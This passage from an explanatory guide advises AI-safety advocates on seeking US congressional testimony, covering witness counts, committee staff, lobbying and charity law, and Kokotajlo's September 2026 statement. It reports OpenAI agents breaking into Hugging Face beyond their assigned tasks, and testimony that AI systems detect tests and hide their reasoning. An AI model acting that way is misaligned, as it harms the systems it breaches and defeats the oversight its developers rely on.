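| Senate Commerce, 8 May 2025 | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Lisa Su (AMD), Michael Intrator (CoreWeave), Brad Smith (Microsoft) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
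| House select committee on China, 25 June 2025 | Thomas Mahnken (Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments), Mark Beall (AI Policy Network), Jack Clark (Anthropic) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Senate Judiciary subcommittee, 16 September 2025 | Jane Doe, Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine (parents), Robbie Torney (Common Sense Media), Mitch Prinstein (American Psychological Association) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
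| House Homeland Security subcommittee, 4 June 2026 | Sandra Joyce (Google), Chris Meserole (Frontier Model Forum), Jack Cable (Corridor Security), Matthew Guariglia (Electronic Frontier Foundation) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Senate Homeland Security subcommittee, 30 September 2026 | Chris Painter (METR), Marius Hobbhahn (Apollo Research), Paul Ohm (Georgetown University), Kurt Gaudette (Dragos), Daniel Kokotajlo (AI Futures Project) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
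| House Science subcommittee, 1 December 2026 | Gevorg Grigoryan (Generate:Biomedicines), Donald Overton (A11yVets), Olivia Gámez Holzhaus (Rhodium Scientific), Terence Tao (University of California, Los Angeles) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 29 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 18 |

AI industry witnesses made up 28% of the total and safety researchers 7%. Each figure depends heavily on a single hearing, because half the industry witnesses sat on the May 2025 panel and both safety researchers appeared on 30 September 2026.

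The totals also depend on how witnesses are coded. Counting every company and trade body, including the cybersecurity firms Corridor and Dragos, raises the business total to at least 11, or 38%, not far above the adjusted baseline of 32%. A looser definition of safety researcher might include Beall, Torney and Prinstein, which would raise that group from two to five.

Under the stricter definition, no hearing in the table put an AI industry witness and an independent safety researcher on the same panel. The closest case is Beall, who raised the loss of human control while sitting beside Anthropic's Clark. Such panels are possible, though, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified alongside Bengio and Russell at the second hearing Leach studied.

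A panel without companies can also be one-sided. All five witnesses at the September 2025 chatbot hearing wanted some form of required safety testing, according to IAPP's *Age content restrictions could be coming next for AI chatbots*. They were as united on this as the executives in May 2025 were on a single federal approach.

The panel with the most safety expertise was at "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", which Josh Hawley chaired on 30 September 2026. The hearing's main example was the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, one of the incidents companies disclosed that summer. Among the witnesses, Painter and Hobbhahn lead organisations that evaluate AI models for dangerous behaviour, Ohm is a law professor, and Gaudette's firm protects industrial systems.

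Hawley had taken a position before the hearing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported three weeks before it that he was opening an investigation into OpenAI, and the day before the hearing he announced a bill to make AI companies liable for reckless design. Several witnesses supported his case for new rules. Hobbhahn recommended mandatory evaluations during development, and Ohm urged strict liability, under which a developer could owe damages even if it had not been careless. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reported that Gaudette focused on more practical help for utilities, such as a clearer federal contact during attacks.

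No AI companies appeared at the hearing, but Hawley said he had invited Altman, who declined. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the invitation arrived on the Friday before the Wednesday hearing, and that OpenAI had held "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" with members of both parties in both chambers. A careful count would record Altman as invited but absent, because counting only those who appeared makes it look as though Hawley left the companies out.

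## How to seek and use a chance to testify

Committees usually settle their witness lists before they announce a hearing, so an advocate has to start seeking a seat well before the announcement. House Judiciary Committee Democrats posted their page for the 2 April 2025 AI hearing on 26 March. Anyone who first contacted the committee that day, a week before the hearing, probably had no chance of testifying.

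No rule governs how to get a committee's attention, so seeking an invitation to testify is a matter of custom and common sense. Most of a witness's duties after the invitation come from chamber rules or federal law.

### Finding the committee

No single committee handles all AI hearings. In the first week of December 2026, the U.S. Senate's *Hearings & Meetings* page listed an Aging Committee hearing on caregivers and AI and a Banking Committee hearing on export controls. The export controls listing did not mention AI, so a search for "AI" would have missed it, even though such controls affect who can buy advanced AI chips. Some law firms publish digests that help readers find relevant hearings. Akin's *AI Hearings* (2025), for instance, covered the Senate Judiciary hearing on chatbots and another on how federal and state AI policy should fit together.

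Starting from the policy one wants makes it easier to find the right committee. Legal liability generally belongs to the Judiciary committees. Technical standards belong to Commerce in the Senate and Science in the House, and export controls to Banking in the Senate and Foreign Affairs in the House. If someone has already introduced a bill, Congress.gov shows which committee has it.

The committee with jurisdiction over a bill may not be the one friendliest to a witness. In September 2026, the Senate panel most sympathetic to safety researchers was the Homeland Security subcommittee that held the "Rogue AI" hearing. But Senate Commerce was negotiating a bipartisan AI bill, so a group that wanted to change that bill needed to talk to Commerce. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported that OpenAI was the most supportive of those talks, while Anthropic,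 Democrats and safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself.

### Approaching the staff

Each committee has separate majority and minority staffs, and an advocate should find the person on each who handles AI. A phone call to each office is often enough. If the advocate's own senator or representative sits on the committee, that member's office is a good place to start, since it has a reason to take a constituent's call. The chair's staff have more seats to fill, but the ranking member's staff, who have only one, may be looking harder for a witness.

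Researchers should offer congressional staff help before asking to testify. Staff need people who can explain a technical incident on the day it happens or find the flaw in a draft definition, and they are more likely to invite someone who has already done this for them. Gold (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that labs and advocacy groups were both giving congressional staff feedback on an AI safety bill before its release, so a researcher who waits for the published text joins the discussion late.

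When a hearing looks likely, the advocate can offer staff a short package:

- One named expert who has agreed to testify and is free on the likely dates. "Someone from our team" gives staff nobody to interview.
- A biography of about 100 words that includes current and past employers and main funders.
- A one-page summary of what the expert would tell the committee, with the evidence for it.
- One specific policy point.

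The policy point is often the weakest part. "Congress should take AI safety seriously" gives a member nothing to put in a bill. A more useful version is "Developers should have to tell the Commerce Department within three days when a model breaks into an outside system", which specifies who must act, what they must do and when. A member can disagree with it, or ask an executive on the same panel whether the company would accept it.

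A link to a recording of the expert speaking also helps. So does suggesting a second possible witness from a different background, because staff who already have an academic may still need a former regulator.

### When no seat is available

An advocate who can't get a seat has several other ways to reach members. Each gives up something that a witness would have.

| Route | Publicity | Questioning | Public record |
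|---|---|---|---|
| Seat on the panel | Often high | Members question the witness, and other witnesses can respond | Transcript and written statement |
| Written statement for the hearing record | Very little | None | The statement, if the committee accepts it |
| Suggested questions for members | Goes to the member who asks | Witnesses must respond in public, but the author can't follow up | Question and answer, usually without the author's name |
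| Questions for the record | Very little | Written answers, with no live follow-up | Usually both, though answers may be late or missing |
| Private briefing | Only what participants tell the press | Often frank, but opponents may be absent | Usually none |

A written statement is the easiest to arrange, since it needs only a willing committee member or a committee that accepts statements directly. At the April 2025 House Judiciary hearing, Scott Fitzgerald, a Wisconsin Republican, submitted a statement by Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He also submitted a letter from SIIA, a technology trade association, dated six days after the hearing. These were among 22 documents that members put in the record, not counting questions and answers. Lou Correa, a California Democrat, submitted 13 press articles. Few people will read every item. The U.S. Senate also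 warns that a printed hearing may take months or years to appear, so it makes sense to publish the statement independently on the day of the hearing and send it to reporters.

When every witness on the panel is an executive, suggesting questions is probably the best substitute for testifying. An advocate can send congressional staff two or three questions, each with a sentence on why it matters and what an evasive answer would sound like. A question such as "Which outside organisation tested this model, and did you delay release because of anything it found?" is hard to answer with generalities. The advocate gets no credit and can't correct a misleading reply, but the executive has to respond on camera.

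Only members can send questions for the record, so an advocate needs a member's help here too. Correa sent questions to all four witnesses after the April 2025 hearing, but the committee page shows answers from only one, Jessica Melugin. These questions work best for facts and figures that a witness could reasonably claim not to remember at the hearing.

### Bernie Sanders's briefing

A member who doesn't chair a committee can still hold a briefing. The letterhead on Sanders's letter to three AI executives (2026) lists him as ranking member of the Senate health and labour committee, so he could not schedule a hearing there on his own authority. He invited colleagues to a private meeting instead.

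Curi (2026), in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, reported a week in advance that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, would address senators from 4 to 5 pm on 16 September. Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in, would join him. Sanders's invitation cited a viral post by Jacob Coxon, who had just quit Anthropic because he thought neither it nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, took the dangers seriously. The timing was good because the speakers could explain something senators had already read about.

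Fourlis (2026), in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, an article for HuffPost's Greek edition, reported that Hinton attended the closed briefing and warned as he left that perhaps a year remained to set limits. After the briefing, Tegmark told Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, that concern about AI was breaking through in Washington. He called for an "FDA for AI", a regulator like the agency that approves medicines. It is less clear whether Cotra spoke as planned.

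The three speakers were due to have an hour with senators, far more than the five minutes a witness usually gets for an opening statement. But the public has to rely on what participants chose to repeat outside. Stan noted beforehand that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. The companies therefore could not dispute the speakers' claims in the room.

Critics can fault safety advocates for briefing senators privately, just as they fault executives for private meetings. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO's Private Dinner with Republican Senators*, Elizabeth Warren attacked Huang for dining with senators after declining to testify at a public hearing in June 2026. The two cases differ because Huang was avoiding questions, while Hinton gives his warnings to anyone who will listen. Still, an advocate who briefs senators privately would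 do well to publish the slides.

Sanders had held a public panel of Chinese and American computer scientists that April. All four panellists agreed that warnings like Hinton's, which put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%, were not overstated, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*. The event got more publicity than a briefing would have, but it included no more disagreement. The newsletter Pekingnology made its own transcript so readers could see what the panellists said.

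A roundtable can include both sides. A House Oversight subcommittee held one on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power" with AI executives, academics and companies that use the technology, according to an article posted by Rep. Min's office. An advocate who wants to challenge a company directly may do better there than at a one-sided briefing, though the discussion can wander. Members at this one raised subjects from the war with Iran to AI's energy use.

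### What a witness must do

House Rule XI requires non-government witnesses to file a "Truth in Testimony" disclosure with their written statement and curriculum vitae. They must list any federal grants or contracts, and any payments from foreign governments, that they or the organisation they represent received in the past 36 months and that relate to the hearing's subject. They must also say whether they are a director, officer or adviser of any organisation with an interest in the subject. The committee publishes the disclosure, if possible a day before the hearing. The Senate has no chamber-wide equivalent, though a committee can ask for similar information.

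Senate witnesses generally have to file their written statement at least a day before the hearing. House committees set their own deadlines, often around 48 hours before. The invitation letter gives the deadline. A witness invited on short notice may have only a few days to write, so it helps to have a draft ready before the invitation comes.

Committee rules or the chair's instructions usually limit the oral statement to five minutes, which a witness would waste by reading the written statement aloud. The written statement can be much longer and should include the sources, definitions and caveats that don't fit in the oral one.

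A witness who knowingly lies to a committee under oath about something material commits perjury. A separate law, section 1001 of title 18 of the US Code, also covers unsworn false statements if they are deliberate and material. It applies to documents that congressional rules require, such as the House disclosure form, and to any committee "investigation or review". It is less certain whether an ordinary policy hearing counts as a review, so witnesses would be wise to assume it does. Each offence carries up to five years in prison. Honest mistakes and forecasts that turn out wrong are not crimes, but a witness who notices an error should correct it in writing as soon as possible.

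### Lobbying and charity rules

Testimony has different treatment under lobbying law and tax law, and groups sometimes confuse the two.

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 does not count testimony to a congressional committee as a lobbying contact. It also exempts statements submitted for a hearing's public record, simple requests for a meeting, and written answers to an official's oral or written request for specific information. But a meeting at which a paid advocate urges staff to support a bill usually counts as a lobbying contact. An organisation that lobbies through its own employees generally has to register if it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter and at least one employee both makes more than one lobbying contact and spends 20% or more of their working time on lobbying over three months.

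Tax law allows charities under section 501(c)(3), which include many research nonprofits, to do only a limited amount of lobbying. A charity can choose to have its limit set as a share of its spending, starting at 20% of the first $500,000 and capped at $1 million a year. Under that system, telling a legislator what the charity thinks of a specific bill or proposal normally counts as lobbying, even in testimony.

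Technical advice does not count towards the limit if it is given in response to a written request from the committee, not just from one member, and is available to every member of the committee. The advice can include a view on a bill if the committee asked for opinions or if the view relates directly to what the committee requested. A charity should therefore get the chair's formal letter before its expert testifies, since an email from one senator's aide isn't enough. It should also check that the letter asks for recommendations, and keep a copy. Private foundations should be especially careful, because they pay a tax on money they spend on lobbying.

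When a charity sends an uninvited statement for the record endorsing a bill, the Lobbying Disclosure Act exempts the statement, but the staff time spent on it probably counts towards the charity's lobbying limit under tax law. A balanced research report may be exempt from that limit as nonpartisan analysis, even if it reaches a conclusion. A group that plans to do a lot of this work should ask a lawyer.

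### Daniel Kokotajlo's five minutes

In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) published the oral statement he gave at the "Rogue AI" hearing. It is a useful example, partly because future witnesses can learn from the parts that could have been better.

He began by saying that part of his job at OpenAI had been to forecast the future of AI. He had resigned because he was losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly and because he wanted to speak more freely, and he now ran a small research nonprofit. In less than half a minute, senators learned both why he might know something and why he might be biased against the company.

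His main claim was that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to automate AI research itself, and that if they succeeded, humans might not notice their AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. He put the chance of automation by the end of 2028 at about 50% and presented this as a personal guess. He compared people's role today to managing AI employees, and their future role to sitting on the board of a company staffed entirely by AIs. A senator could repeat that comparison without knowing machine learning.

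Kokotajlo said the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were exceeding their assigned tasks, and had reasonable-looking scores on tests of whether they would behave as intended. He also quoted Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who had written that he barely looked at raw code anymore. Selsam was a good choice because senators could not dismiss him as an outsider. Kokotajlo then argued that misbehaviour would become harder to spot because AI systems increasingly detect when people are testing them, their written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing, and they are getting very good at hacking.

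Kokotajlo's prediction that tests would soon provide "almost no evidence" about behaviour in new situations is stronger than the examples in the speech support. A hostile senator could have asked why Congress should then require companies to test their models at all, and Kokotajlo would have needed a short answer ready.

He ended by asking for much more transparency. He said that METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had been allowed to investigate only one of several incidents and had just six days on OpenAI's premises. He also asked for computing power to be moved away from automating AI research. He said OpenAI and Anthropic each used around half of their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested 10% as an example of a lower figure.

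The six-day detail makes Kokotajlo's first request memorable, but he did not say what the law should require. He could have asked for a duty to report every serious incident and a right for outside investigators to see the logs. His second request included a number, but he did not explain how the limit would work. Someone would have to define AI research and development, measure the computing power used for it and penalise companies that exceed the limit. Such details belong in a written statement, and Kokotajlo did file a longer one, but a senator who heard only the speech would not know what to put in a bill.

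The published text runs to about 940 words, which would take more than six minutes at a normal speaking pace. The requests come after roughly 720 words. If the chair had cut him off before then, the committee might have heard the warning but missed what he wanted it to do. A witness with five minutes should aim for about 650 words and mention the main request in the first minute.

### Funding and party politics

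A researcher can complete the House disclosure form honestly and still leave out a grant from an AI company, or from a donor who owns shares in one. If a member brings up that grant during questions, the rest of the exchange is likely to be about the money, so it is better to list the grant in the biography. The same goes for money from groups that campaign for AI regulation, since an industry-friendly member might bring it up.

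Members may also want a witness mainly to use against the other party. Before accepting, a witness can ask staff what the chair hopes to show, who else will testify, and whether the chair has a bill to promote. Josh Hawley had a bill on AI liability to promote at the "Rogue AI" hearing, but Kokotajlo's oral statement left liability out and asked for other things. Witnesses can usually choose what to ask for in this way, and can also offer to brief the other party's staff beforehand. If a member asks for an attack on a political opponent, a witness can reply, "I can speak to the technical question."

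None of this guarantees fair treatment, so a witness should practise with someone who interrupts. It's also reasonable to turn down an invitation if staff want to write the testimony.

### After the change of majority

The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterms changes whom to approach. When a chamber changes hands, each committee's ranking member is usually next in line to become chair, and the old chair often becomes ranking member. If an advocate has spent two years talking only to the old chair's staff, those staff will then have far fewer witness seats to offer. In the Senate, Warren would be next in line to chair the Banking committee, and Sanders the health and labour committee. But members also retire or change committees, so an advocate should check each committee's website in January before writing to anyone.

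The best time to approach Democratic staff is before then, while they are planning their first hearings. They may well want AI witnesses. Mills (2026) reported in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* in late November that top Democrats were calling for new restrictions after Axios described safety alarms inside the leading AI companies. By convention, the House majority gets about two-thirds of a committee's staff budget, so House Democrats will be hiring, and new staff will need to learn about AI quickly.

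Republican staff are still worth knowing because they will suggest the minority witnesses. Republican members may also find it harder to dismiss a safety researcher whom those staff recommend. Hawley has already shown that a Republican may want safety researchers as witnesses.

Bills that have not passed lapse when the old Congress ends in early January, so a one-page summary that cites a 2026 bill number will soon be out of date. The House also readopts its rules at the start of each Congress and may change the disclosure form, so a witness invited in 2027 should ask the committee clerk for the current form.
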